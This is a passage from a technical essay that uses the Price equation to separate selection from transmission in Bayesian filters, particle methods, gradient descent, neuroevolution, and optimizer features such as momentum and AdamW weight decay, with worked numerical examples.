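The unweighted average of Δz is zero because the prior was symmetrical. The −0.016 is therefore entirely the covariance of w and Δz that separates the two forms of the equation. It is negative because seeing a head gave more weight to the bias of 0.7, which tends to fall in a swap. Iacovacci applies the same split to mutation, with fitness as the trait. In the coin example, the chance of a head corresponds to fitness.

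Iacovacci argues that the transmission term measures a causal effect if fitness values stay constant and mutations occur independently of the effect they would have on fitness. Both conditions hold for the coins as long as we keep scoring them by their chance of landing heads.

A possible swap can also raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. If a tenth of the coins in the box had a bias of 0.9, that bias would have a probability of 0.03 after the first possible swap, even if its prior were zero. But whoever designs the filter has to know that such coins might be in the box.

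### Filters and the replicator-mutator equation

Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that biologists already had an equation for this cycle. The replicator-mutator equation adds mutation to the replicator equation:

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼKⱼᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ

Here xⱼ is the share of type j, fⱼ is its fitness, and Kⱼᵢ is the probability that its offspring are of type i. Statisticians use the same formula for prediction in a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and each observation depends on the current state. Fitness corresponds to the likelihood, and mutation to the random changes in the hidden state.

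The mutation step of the replicator-mutator equation isn't a Bayesian update on its own, because it uses no data, but the whole cycle is ordinary Bayesian inference about a quantity that changes over time. Iacovacci cites Akyıldız's note as showing that the equation cannot be a Bayesian update, which is a stronger claim than Akyıldız made.

Akyıldız also describes a "mutator-replicator" equation, which applies mutation before selection and matches a filter's estimate just after an observation. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024) point out in *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* that the order matters in discrete time. If the possible swap comes before the head is observed rather than after, the average bias ends at 0.553 instead of 0.537, because a swap doesn't change the equal starting probabilities.

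The order of the swap and the head can reverse the sign of the transmission term. Suppose we treat the possible swap and the head that follows as one interval. The members are the possible biases before the swap, and their relative fitnesses are 0.72, 1 and 1.28. The selection term is 0.037 and the transmission term is +0.016. Observing the head reweights the descendants of each original bias, and this reweighting counts as transmission. If we give each step its own interval, the swap contributes zero and the head contributes 0.053 through selection.

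As the steps get shorter, the difference between the two orders disappears. Pathiraja and Wacker note that fitness also needs converting in this limit. The growth factor per step becomes a growth rate, which is the factor's logarithm, so a factor of 1 (no growth) becomes a rate of 0. In continuous time, the log-likelihood therefore replaces the likelihood.

Akyıldız thinks evolution is more like tracking than learning, because filters tend to forget old observations exponentially fast. In the coin example, each possible swap multiplies the effect of the first head by 0.7. Without further tosses, less than 3% of that effect would remain after ten possible swaps.

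He also suggests using the total probability of the data to compare mutation mechanisms. His note gives this probability as the sum of the average fitnesses, but it should be their product. For two heads in a row, the product is 0.5 × 0.553 = 0.277 without coin swaps and 0.5 × 0.537 = 0.269 with them. For a head and then a tail, it is 0.223 without swaps and 0.231 with them, so a change of result is mild evidence for swapping.

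### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard method when the hidden quantity changes by a linear rule and all the errors follow bell curves. Suppose our estimate of a ship's distance from port has an average of 20 km and a variance of 4. The ship then sails 10 km farther out, and wind and currents add a random error with a variance of 5. The filter's predict step moves the average to 30 km and raises the variance to 9.

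A radar reading with an error variance of 3 then puts the ship at 34 km. The update moves the average 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 of the way to the reading, to 33 km, and lowers the variance from 9 to 2.25.

| Step | Selection term (km) | Transmission term (km) | Average afterwards (km) | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 0 | +10 | 30 | 9 |
| Update | +3 | 0 | 33 | 2.25 |

Frank writes the update as a metric times a force. The metric is the variance before the reading, 9, and the force is the gap divided by the total variance, 4/12, so the update is 9 × 4/12 = 3 km. The earlier example of stabilizing selection is also a Kalman filter, with an observation variance of 4 and process noise of 0.2.

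The ten kilometres in the transmission term represent what the navigator knows about the ship's speed, rather than error or exploration. Without the predict step, the variance would still be 4 and the radar reading would move the average only from 20 to 28 km.

### Filtering in continuous time

*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) extends the match to hidden quantities that change continuously and can take any value. A trait's fitness depends on the squared gap between the observation it would produce and the actual one. Mutation follows the same rule as the hidden quantity, with the same steady drift and random movement.

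Continuous observation noise is so jagged that the record has no slope at any moment, but their fitness function requires one. They replace the noise with short straight lines, which gives the record a slope, and then make the lines shorter and shorter. In the limit, the replicator-mutator equation becomes the Zakai equation, which describes the filter's distribution before it is rescaled to a total of one.

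The theorem has several conditions:

- The functions for the drift and for the observations must be smooth, and neither they nor their differences may grow faster than in proportion to distance.
- The random parts of the movement and of the observations must have positive variance in every direction.
- Both equations must start from the same smooth, bounded distribution.
- A further inequality limits the strength of selection, and it gets stricter as the time horizon gets longer. For the standard filter that strength is fixed at 1, so the inequality in effect limits the horizon.

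The convergence holds at each trait value separately, which is weaker than convergence of the whole curve. Pathiraja and Wacker accepted this weaker result so that they could cover unbounded observation functions. Earlier work had assumed bounded functions, which excludes even the Kalman filter.

In the linear case, the change in the filter's average has a transmission term due to the drift and a selection term due to the observations. Pathiraja and Wacker then ask what happens if the filter's rule for movement is wrong, so that the transmission term lacks part of the true drift.

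The fitness function has two adjustable numbers, r and s. The number r sets how strongly selection favors traits that fit the data. Traits close to the population's average have higher fitness when s is positive and lower fitness when s is negative. The ordinary Kalman filter has r = 1 and s = 0.

We can apply their formulas to a simple case. The hidden quantity drifts upwards by 1 per unit of time, the filter assumes no drift, and the random movement and the observation noise each have a variance of 1 per unit of time.

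| Filter | r | s | Filter's own variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best r with s = 0 | 3.23 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| Best r and s with the correct variance | 0.45 | −0.76 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The ordinary filter lags behind the truth by 1 on average. Stronger selection reduces the lag to 0.56, but the filter's own variance is then far too small. Pathiraja and Wacker prove that, for a single hidden quantity, infinitely many pairs of r and s give the lowest error and only one also gives the right variance. In this example, that pair favors traits that differ from the average.

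Selection can therefore partly make up for drift missing from the transmission term. Correcting the drift itself would work better, since it would reduce the error to 1.

### Particle methods

A computer can't store a separate probability for every point on a continuous scale. Particle methods instead store a sample of points, called particles, each with a weight. A basic particle filter first moves every particle at random according to the rule for how the hidden quantity changes. It then weights the particles by their likelihood and resamples them, copying particles with large weights and deleting many of those with small ones.

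The particles' random movement goes into the transmission term. Their weighting and copying go into the selection term, as does the randomness of resampling, which might give a particle with a relative weight of 1.4 either one copy or two.

If the hidden quantity stays fixed, repeated resampling leaves many copies of fewer and fewer distinct values. A step that moves the particles can restore the variety. Pathiraja and Wacker say that particle versions of Bayesian updating need a mutation or exploration step, and that it helps when there are many unknown quantities. They also describe methods that reach the posterior by moving the particles instead of reweighting them.

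The ship's update can move each particle from x km to 33 + 0.5 × (x − 30) km, so particles at 24, 30 and 36 km move to 30, 33 and 36 km. The average rises from 30 to 33 km and the variance falls from 9 to 2.25, as before. But every particle has one descendant, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 3 km.

The prior, data and posterior are the same as in the Kalman filter. The transmission term is empty if the members are hypotheses with fixed values, and the selection term is empty if they are particles that move. So whether Bayesian updating is pure selection depends on how one carries out the update.

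### Movement that leaves the posterior unchanged

Another way to restore variety is to move the particles at random, using a rule that leaves the posterior unchanged. A common choice is the Metropolis rule, which proposes a new value for each particle and always accepts it if its posterior probability is at least as high as the old value's. Otherwise, the rule accepts the new value with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.

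Return to the coin after one head, with nobody swapping it, and suppose 1,500 particles match the posterior exactly: 300 at 0.3, 500 at 0.5 and 700 at 0.7. For each particle, the rule proposes one of the other two values with equal probability. The expected numbers of moves are:

| Pair of values | Upward moves | Downward moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 150 | 150 |
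| 0.5 and 0.7 | 250 | 250 |

About 1,100 of the 1,500 particles move, but we can see this only by following individual particles, because the expected number at each value stays the same. The expected transmission term is therefore zero for every property of a hypothesis, including the average bias, the squared distance from any fixed point and the upper tail. Blind mutation, by contrast, raises the expected squared distance.

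The zero is the sum of two opposite effects. If the rule accepted every proposal, the average bias would fall by 0.08, because more particles start at 0.7, where they can only move down, than at 0.3, where they can only move up. Rejecting some proposals raises the average by the same 0.08. Rejection is a kind of selection among possible moves, but it happens within each particle's line of descent, so it counts as transmission.

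The term is zero only if the particles already match the posterior. If careless resampling has left all 1,500 particles at 0.7, the same rule has an expected transmission term of −0.157, which moves the average from 0.7 to 0.543, close to the correct 0.553. It also restores the two lost values, putting about 320 particles at 0.3 and 540 at 0.5.

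## The gradient step: selection or transmission

Gradient descent also moves values instead of reweighting them, and it usually moves only one set. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, currently at 2, and its loss is (θ − 5)². The slope is 2(θ − 5) = −6, so with a step size η of 0.1 the new value is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6.

The network is a population of one, which has no variance, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.6. The selection term is also zero for a network with a billion parameters, because the parameters are all traits of one member.

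On a literal reading of the Price equation, the whole gradient step is transmission. Yet Frank puts the same step in Mf, the part of his force-metric-bias law that he derives from the selection term. The two readings define the population's members and the variation among them differently.

### Movement and reweighting

Training several networks separately doesn't create a selection term. The three networks in the table have the same loss function as before, and each starts with a third of the weight. We can either give each network a gradient step or keep its parameters fixed and shift weight towards the networks with lower losses.

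| Network | θ before | Loss before | θ after a gradient step | Share after reweighting instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.256 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2.6 | 0.330 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5.8 | 0.414 |
| Average θ | 3 | | 3.4 | 3.4 |

We chose the strength of the reweighting so that both methods raise the average by 0.4. This increase is all transmission with gradient steps, because every network keeps its share, and all selection with reweighting, because no network changes.

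Gradient steps lower the average loss from 8.67 to 5.55, while reweighting lowers it to 7.48. With more steps, gradient descent takes all three networks to θ = 5, where the loss is zero. Repeated reweighting ends with all the weight on C, which still has θ = 6 and a loss of 1. If we removed C at the start, A and B would train the same way under gradient descent, but reweighting could never raise the average θ above 2.

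Some training methods combine selection with gradient steps. Frank mentions algorithms that train a population of networks by gradient descent and occasionally replace a weak network with a copy of a strong one. Suppose we do this after the gradient step above, replacing A with a copy of C. The average θ is then 4.73. The relative fitnesses are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which gives a selection term of 1.67 and a transmission term of 0.07. Each network took the same step as before, but the transmission term is smaller than the 0.4 we got without copying because A's large improvement no longer counts and C's small decrease in θ counts twice.

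In continuous time, the split is simpler. Let vᵢ be the velocity of member i's parameter, and let rᵢ be the growth rate of its weight before we rescale the weights to add to one. Its share then changes at a rate of qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), and the average parameter changes at a rate of

dθ̄/dt = Cov(r, θ) + E(v)

The covariance term comes from reweighting, and the average velocity comes from movement. Fitness drops out of the second term because relative fitness is close to one over a very short interval. Halving the interval halves both main terms but reduces the covariance between fitness and Δθ to a quarter, so the weighted and unweighted forms of the Price equation agree as the interval approaches zero.

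Networks trained separately all have the same r, so the covariance is zero. This is true for any step size, so shortening the steps does not turn gradient descent into selection.

### A flow with both terms

Crucinio and Pathiraja (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo approximations of Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao gradient flows*, study a method that moves and reweights at the same time. Its purpose is to draw samples from a target distribution π. It starts from another distribution μ and steadily lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence of μ from π:

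∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ∇log(μ/π)) + μ(log(π/μ) − average of log(π/μ))

The first part, the Wasserstein flow, moves points with velocity ∇log π − ∇log μ, towards higher target density and away from crowded areas. If π is proportional to e^(−loss), the ∇log π term is gradient descent on the loss. The second part, the Fisher–Rao flow, leaves the points where they are and gives more weight to those where μ is too low compared with π.

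We can calculate the Price terms when both distributions are bell curves. Let μ have mean m and variance C, and let π have mean m\* and variance C\*. Then, per unit of time,

selection term = C × (m\* − m)/C\*

transmission term = (m\* − m)/C\*

The push away from crowded places averages to zero. The reweighting and movement terms both contain the same force, (m\* − m)/C\*. Reweighting multiplies this force by the population variance, but movement leaves it unscaled and so would continue even if the variance were zero.

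Crucinio and Pathiraja compare the flows on two targets, starting each time from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Target | Selection term at the start | Transmission term at the start | Selection divided by transmission once C equals C\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 20, variance 0.1 | 200 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Mean 1, variance 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

These ratios fit the results. Movement alone was faster for the narrow target, and reweighting alone was eventually faster for the wide one. In theory, the combined flow is always at least as close to the target as either flow alone.

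Crucinio and Pathiraja approximate the combined flow with particles. Each cycle resamples the particles according to their weights, moves each one a distance γ times the slope of log π, and adds random noise with variance 2γ. It then estimates how crowded each particle's new position is and gives the particle a weight of

(π/estimated density)^(1 − e^(−γ))

With γ = 0.1, a particle gets about 7% more weight than another if the ratio of target density to crowding is twice as high at its position. As in a basic particle filter, only the moves count as transmission in the Price equation.

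In their experiments, this algorithm was less sensitive to the starting distribution than algorithms that only move or only reweight.

### How Frank gets a gradient from the selection term

Frank starts with a real population and the straight-line version of the selection term that van Veelen criticized. If f is the slope of relative fitness on the parameter, the selection term is

Cov(w, θ) = f × Var(θ)

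With several parameters, f becomes a list of slopes, one for each parameter with the others held fixed, and the variance becomes the covariance matrix M. The selection term is then Mf. Biologists know this as the Lande equation. Frank calls f the force and M the metric, because M determines how far a given force moves the average in each direction.

So far this is an identity. Frank then lets the population shrink towards a point. Suppose that two members lie at equal distances on either side of θ = 2, and that a member's relative fitness is 1 plus 0.1 times the amount by which its loss is below average.

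| Positions of the two members | Variance, M | Slope of relative fitness, f | Selection term, Mf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1.99 and 2.01 | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |

As the population shrinks toward a single parameter value, the slope f generally approaches the gradient of log fitness, provided that fitness is a smooth function of the parameter. But the covariance matrix M goes to zero, and so does the selection term. To obtain a gradient step, Frank replaces the covariance matrix with a metric that the algorithm's designer chooses. For gradient descent, M becomes η times the identity matrix. Here f is the slope of performance itself, which is 6 at θ = 2, so with η = 0.1 the step is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

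The first replacement is a limit, in which the regression slope becomes a gradient, but the second is not, because the covariance matrix converges to zero.

Frank argues that we can use the formula without a population because M, f, the bias and the noise are sufficient to calculate the change in the average. If two populations have the same values of these quantities, their averages change by the same amount, however else the populations differ. The formula calculates the step correctly, but this doesn't show that the single network has variation, or that any part of the change came from a change in shares.

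The replacement also changes what the second term contains. In the population version, Frank's bias b equals the transmission term, so it includes every change in a member's parameters. In the single-vector version, b includes only deterministic changes that the force doesn't produce, such as momentum. This definition excludes the gradient step from the transmission term. Frank says the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning" in this case.

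Other algorithms use other metrics. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature of the loss, which is 2 in our example, so M is 0.5 and the step is 0.5 × 6 = 3. This takes θ from 2 directly to 5. Frank also discusses a metric based on Fisher information, which requires a probability distribution over alternative parameter values. As he acknowledges, a single vector has no alternatives, so we must invent them. One natural choice is to give each value a probability proportional to e^(−loss). In our example, this imaginary population has a variance of 0.5, the same as Newton's metric, but its average is 5, while the actual network is at 2.

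The designer chooses M, so writing a step as Mf tells us little by itself. Suppose only the first of two parameters affects performance, so the force is (1, 0), and an algorithm takes the step (1, 5). This step equals Mf if the rows of M are (1, 5) and (5, 26), which is a valid metric. Some valid M exists for every step that goes uphill in performance. In a real population, the matrix would be an empirical finding that the two traits vary together, so that selection on one also moves the other, but a matrix the designer chose may only be a restatement of the step.

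Grimmer (2026) makes a related complaint in *Direct From Darwin*, calling Frank's law taxonomic rather than generative because it sorts the parts of an algorithm without showing which evolutionary process could carry out the algorithm. Frank describes the law at this stage as a notational partition and claims that its value lies in the comparisons it makes possible. For example, the comparison with Newton's method shows that a population's variance and an algorithm's correction for curvature serve the same function.

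### What the chosen metric assumes

The formula for gradient descent can also resemble a genetic covariance. To find how much a small gradient step changes any property of a network, such as its output for one picture, we multiply the property's slope by the loss's slope for each parameter, add up the products, and multiply the sum by −η. The sum corresponds to the covariance between a trait and fitness.

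According to *Fruit of Preterition*, the genetic covariance matrix of a population's traits is the same as the neural tangent kernel if mutation is isotropic, meaning equally strong and independent in every direction. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that measures how much a network's outputs change together when its parameters change.

For example, suppose a network's output is 2a + b and the loss falls by 1 for each unit of output. Gradient descent with learning rate η raises a by 2η and b by η, so the output rises by 5η. In a population where a and b vary independently, each with variance η, the variance of the output is 4η + η = 5η. If relative fitness rises by 1 per unit of output, the selection term is also 5η. But if only b varies, the selection term is η, while gradient descent on both parameters still raises the output by 5η.

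The match also has to hold over time. Frank points out that strong selection uses up variation in the directions it acts on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. Gradient descent with a fixed η therefore resembles a population whose variation stays the same in every direction, no matter how much selection has occurred.

Some algorithms do maintain real variation. Frank describes CMA-ES, which scatters candidates around a central value, ranks them by performance, and moves the centre towards the best ones. It also adjusts the covariance of the next batch to fit the landscape. In a simplified version, the centre is at 2, and the candidates at 1 and 3 get weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The new centre is 2.6, as in the gradient step, but here the increase of 0.6 is a selection term because the weights of two actual candidates changed.

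### Members inside the network

A single network can also be a population if we count its parts as members. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) treats a classifier with N parameters as a weighted ensemble of N smaller classifiers, called experts. In the "lazy" limit, these experts stay fixed throughout training. The paper finds that the Bayesian update of the experts' weights is equivalent to a scaled and projected form of stochastic gradient descent.

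Reweighting a mixture of forecasts can be a gradient step. Suppose two experts give rain a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, and each has a weight of 0.5, so their joint forecast is 0.65. If it rains, the slope of the log of the joint forecast with respect to each expert's weight is 0.9/0.65 = 1.38 for the first and 0.4/0.65 = 0.62 for the second. These slopes equal the experts' relative fitnesses under Bayes' theorem. The projection subtracts their average, 1, to keep the total weight constant, and the scaling multiplies each result by the current weight, 0.5. Adding these changes to the weights gives 0.69 and 0.31, which raises the joint forecast to 0.75 entirely through selection.

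In this account, the members are experts and the trait is an expert's forecast, so the account doesn't contradict the literal reading of a network as one member. It is also limited, because outside the lazy limit the experts themselves improve during training, and that improvement belongs in the transmission term.

### Keeping or rejecting one mutant

A different argument for the selection reading starts with random mutation and shows that selection among the mutants produces gradient steps. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple form of neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by mutation and selection. Each step creates a mutant by adding independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to every parameter of one network. Under the Metropolis rule, the mutant always replaces the original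 if it doesn't raise the loss, and replaces it with probability e^(−βΔL) if it raises the loss by ΔL. A larger β makes the rule stricter.

As the mutations get smaller, the average step approaches −(βσ²/2) times the slope of the loss. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus noise. Mutations up and down the slope are equally common, but the rule rejects some of those that raise the loss, and rejects more of them where the slope is steeper.

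We can check the formula on a loss with a constant slope of 2, setting β = 1 and using mutations of a single size that are equally likely to go up or down.

| Mutation size | Chance of keeping an upward mutation | Actual average step | Step from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.9% | −0.00906 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | −0.000099 | −0.0001 |

The smaller mutations fit the formula better, but the average step is then a hundredth the size of a mutation. The steady movement down the slope would match the typical random movement only after about 10,000 steps.

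If β is infinite, the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step then points straight down the slope and is about 0.4σ long, however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues compare this with clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of a step.

They tested the strict rule on two networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The first had 90 parameters. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. The second had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In a third test, with β = 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. The match did not hold when the mutations were too large.

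These results concern average paths. For the 7,489-parameter network, we calculate that the random part of a typical step under the strict rule is about 150 times as long as the average movement down the slope.

The Price equation can describe this algorithm in two ways. Over a whole step, all of the change is transmission, as it was for the particles that followed the Metropolis rule. We can also count the original and its mutant as two members with equal shares, and treat the mutation and the choice between them as separate intervals. If a mutant is 0.1 lower and replaces the original, creating it lowers the average by 0.05 through transmission, and choosing it adds another drop of 0.05 through selection. Averaged over all mutations in the first row of the table, the transmission term is zero and the selection term is −0.00906, which is the entire gradient step.

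Ordinary gradient descent has no such finer interval. The computer calculates the slope directly, without making a mutant that it could reject.

### The best of many mutants

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start instead from a population genetics model in which selection is strong and mutation is so rare that each mutation spreads through the population or disappears before the next arises. Their algorithm tries random changes of a limited size, evaluates each separately, and keeps the best if it improves performance.

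The chosen change provably approaches the gradient step as the random changes get smaller and their number goes to infinity. Over a very short distance the loss has a nearly constant slope, so the best change of a given length points straight downhill. With enough random tries, one will come arbitrarily close to that change.

The number of random directions that must be tried is a serious obstacle. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is one in six with two parameters, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with a hundred. They agree that this is unrealistic for neural networks, but argue that the search doesn't need to find that one direction, because many others also lower the loss. Gradient steps based on small batches of data also vary in direction. In their network, two such steps based on four examples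 each were most often about 80 degrees apart.

To test this, they trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, choosing from 20 random changes at each step. The network reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. This is evidence that selection among a few random changes can train a network of this size, but not that the steps resemble gradient steps. The best of 20 random directions would typically be about 89 degrees from the gradient, and would gain only about 2% as much as a gradient step of the same length.

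### Several mutants and recombination

Neither proof covers a population in which several mutants compete. Whitelam and colleagues average over networks that never interact, and Kucharavy and colleagues assume that mutations occur one at a time. Both also leave out recombination.

The basic result doesn't depend on the particular rules Whitelam and colleagues used for choosing mutants. Grimmer objects that they took these rules from physics, and that this makes the result of little use to biologists. Suppose instead that a parent competes with one mutant, and the mutant's chance of winning rises smoothly from one half as its advantage grows. If an advantage of 0.01 raises that chance to 51%, the average step is σ² times the slope of performance. The result depends on mutations being small and equally likely in all directions, and on better mutants winning more often. If one parameter mutates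 more than another, the average step tilts towards that parameter.

The same argument can apply to a larger population if it has only one mutation at a time. Suppose 1,000 organisms all have θ = 2, and one has a child with θ = 2.1, which raises the average by 0.0001 through transmission. If this mutant's descendants eventually replace the rest, the average rises by another 0.0999 through selection. The population has variation only while the mutant is spreading, so over a single interval covering the whole process, the entire 0.1 would be transmission, as with the drug-resistant bacteria.

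Two helpful mutations may arise at once in different organisms, each in a different parameter. Without recombination, the two lines of descent compete and usually only the better mutation survives, whereas a gradient step would have changed both parameters. Recombination can put both mutations into the same organism, so both can spread. The average change is again proportional to the slope in each direction if all organisms' descendants eventually mix, fitness doesn't depend on which other organisms are in the population, and the mutations are small enough for their benefits to add up.

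Recombination therefore makes it easier to recover gradient steps under these conditions. However, Kucharavy and colleagues found that the helpful changes to their network were nearly at right angles to one another, and concluded that combining them is probably undesirable.

This doesn't follow for small steps, which are the ones their proof covers. Over a small step the slope is nearly flat, so the benefits of two helpful changes at right angles add up. With 20 random directions and 9,854 parameters, combining all the directions in proportion to their effects would gain more than twice as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. Their conclusion might hold for larger steps, where a change that helps on its own can do harm in combination with another.

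### Choosing a reading

The literal reading is the right way to describe an ordinary training run. It starts from the networks that existed, and it correctly implies that training can reach parameter values that no network had at the start. It also separates the effect of training each network from the effect of copying the better ones. But it puts every gradient step in the transmission term, so we can't use it to choose between two ways of calculating the step.

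Frank's reading is better for that purpose. It separates the direction of improvement from the rule that rescales it and lets us compare the rescaling with the variance of a real population. To call the result selection in Price's sense, we would also have to identify members whose shares changed. Both CMA-ES and the ensemble of fixed experts have such members.

Whether a search without access to the slope could follow the same path as gradient descent is a separate question. The results on blind mutants show that it can on average, if the mutations are small enough. It may still need a different amount of computation, and a single run may end in a different place. The noise can also differ. If every training example pushes two parameters in the same direction, batch noise moves them together, whereas independent mutations do not.

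We also can't assume that gradient descent has other features of a population. For example, if the loss has two valleys, a population can have members in both and shift weight between them as conditions change. A single network in one valley can't do this because it has no members in the other.

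## Weight decay, momentum and noise

A training step usually depends on more than the current slope. Weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero, momentum adds earlier slopes, and noise comes from estimating the slope on a random sample of the data. On the literal reading, all three belong to the transmission term, because the network itself changes rather than any population shares. In Frank's law, weight decay and momentum belong to the bias term b, and noise belongs to ξ.

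### Where the bias term comes from

In a population, b is the transmission term, E(wΔθ), which we have already split into Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ). Let C be the variance of Δθ, and let β be the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against Δθ. Then Cov(w, Δθ) = Cβ. Writing γ for E(Δθ) gives

b = Cβ + γ

So γ is the transmission term of the unweighted form, and Cβ is the covariance that distinguishes the two forms. With several parameters, C is a covariance matrix and β is a list of slopes.

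The three networks of the previous section show both parts. Gradient steps changed θ by +0.8 in network A, +0.6 in network B and −0.2 in network C. A copy of network C then replaced network A, so the fitnesses of the three were 0, 1 and 2. The average change γ is 0.4. The variance C of the changes is 0.187 and the slope β is −1.79, so Cβ is −0.33 and b = γ + Cβ is 0.07.

Frank's description of γ as the bias independent of performance is misleading here, because the whole 0.4 came from gradient steps. γ doesn't depend on which networks were copied, but every network moved in the direction that lowered its own loss.

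With only one network, C is zero and γ is the entire step, including the gradient. Frank therefore redefines the symbols for this case. C becomes a metric that rescales the bias, β becomes the slope of performance with respect to the bias, and γ becomes any further bias.

### One step in numbers

Suppose θ = 2, performance has a slope of 3, and the step size η is 0.1. The algorithm keeps a running average m of past slopes, currently 1. At each step it multiplies this average by u = 0.9 and adds 1 − u = 0.1 times the new slope. Weight decay has a strength λ of 0.1. Combining Frank's formulas for momentum and decay gives

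Δθ = η(1 − u) × slope + ηum − ηλθ

| Part of the step | Calculation | Change in θ | Place in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current slope | 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 | +0.03 | Force, Mf |
| Momentum | 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 | +0.09 | Bias, b |
| Weight decay | −0.1 × 0.1 × 2 | −0.02 | Bias, b |
| Total | | +0.10 | |

The parameter moves to 2.1 and the running average rises to 1.2. Most of this step is bias, although the slope is steep and points in the same direction.

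### Weight decay

Whether weight decay is bias depends on what we call the objective. Frank takes the objective to be performance alone, so the decay is an outside pull towards a prior value of zero. But we could subtract a penalty of 0.05θ² from performance and call the result the objective. Subtracting the penalty lowers the slope at θ = 2 by 0.2, to 2.8, and makes the decay part of the force. A Bayesian might prefer this version, because −0.05θ² is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 10.

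Plain gradient descent takes the same step whether weight decay is applied separately (0.1 × 3 − 0.02 = 0.28) or included in the slope as a penalty (0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28). With momentum, the timing differs because a penalty in the slope enters the running average. Only −0.002 of its effect then arrives at once, and the other −0.018 is spread over later steps. The step in the table would be 0.118 instead of 0.10.

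With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the two versions can send a parameter in opposite directions. Adam keeps a second running average, v, of the squared slope. Its step is

Δθ = ηm/(√v + c)

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A penalty in the objective changes both m and v. AdamW instead leaves the penalty out of both averages and subtracts ηλθ separately.

In the following table, every parameter is at θ = 2, η and λ are both 0.1, and the averages of the slopes have converged. A slope's typical size is the square root of its average square, which exceeds its average when the slope varies between samples of data. The last two columns show where θ would settle if the slopes of performance were the same at every value of θ.

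| Average slope | Typical size of slope | Adam step with penalty | AdamW step | Adam with penalty settles at | AdamW settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | +0.100 | +0.080 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.100 | +0.080 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | +0.028 | +0.010 | 30 | 3 |

In the first row, the penalty has no effect on the current step because it lowers m and √v by the same proportion. In the second row, the penalty outweighs the small slope and reverses the step. AdamW shrinks every parameter by the same proportion, whatever its slope.

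AdamW's decay is better described as bias than as a force. To produce a decay of −0.02 after Adam's rescaling, the force would have to be −0.6 in the first row, −0.02 in the second and −2 in the third. The penalty would have to change whenever the running averages did, so no fixed objective produces this force.

The difference matters for current systems because training setups built around newer algorithms such as Muon mostly still use AdamW for some parts of a language model, including the text embeddings (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025, *Is your batch size the problem?*).

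### Momentum

A running average of slopes gives delayed information about performance. In the worked example, the slope of 3 contributes 0.03 to the current step, 0.027 to the next, 0.0243 to the one after, and 0.3 in total. In Frank's law, the initial 0.03 is force and the remaining 0.27 is bias. If we treated many steps as one interval, we could count nearly all of the 0.3 as force.

Frank also puts momentum in different parts of b for different algorithms. For the basic method, named after Boris Polyak, he sets Cβ to zero and puts the 0.09 in γ. For Adam he sets γ to zero and puts the momentum in Cβ, with Adam's rescaling as C and um/(1 − u) as β. (This makes the step too large by a factor of 1/(1 − u), or 10 in our example, which one has to absorb into the step size. He notes that the match is only proportional.)

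If √v is 1 and we ignore c, Adam's formula gives exactly the same step as Polyak's, yet the same 0.09 is independent of performance under one description and associated with it under the other.

As with a chosen metric M, we can write any momentum of a single network as Cβ by choosing β to fit. The division within b therefore depends on our choice of notation. To find out whether momentum is directed change, we have to check where the running average came from and whether it still points uphill.

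In our example, momentum moves the parameter by 0.09 along a slope of 3, which raises performance by about 0.27. If the slope had just turned to −3, the force would be −0.03 and momentum would still be +0.09, so without decay the parameter would move 0.06 in the wrong direction. This can carry the parameter across a dip in performance or past a peak.

Momentum also damps oscillation. If large steps keep overshooting a steep ridge, so the slope across it alternates between 3 and −3, plain gradient descent moves back and forth by 0.3 each step. With momentum, the opposite slopes nearly cancel and the movement shrinks to about 0.016. A steady slope of 0.3 along the ridge still produces its full step of 0.03.

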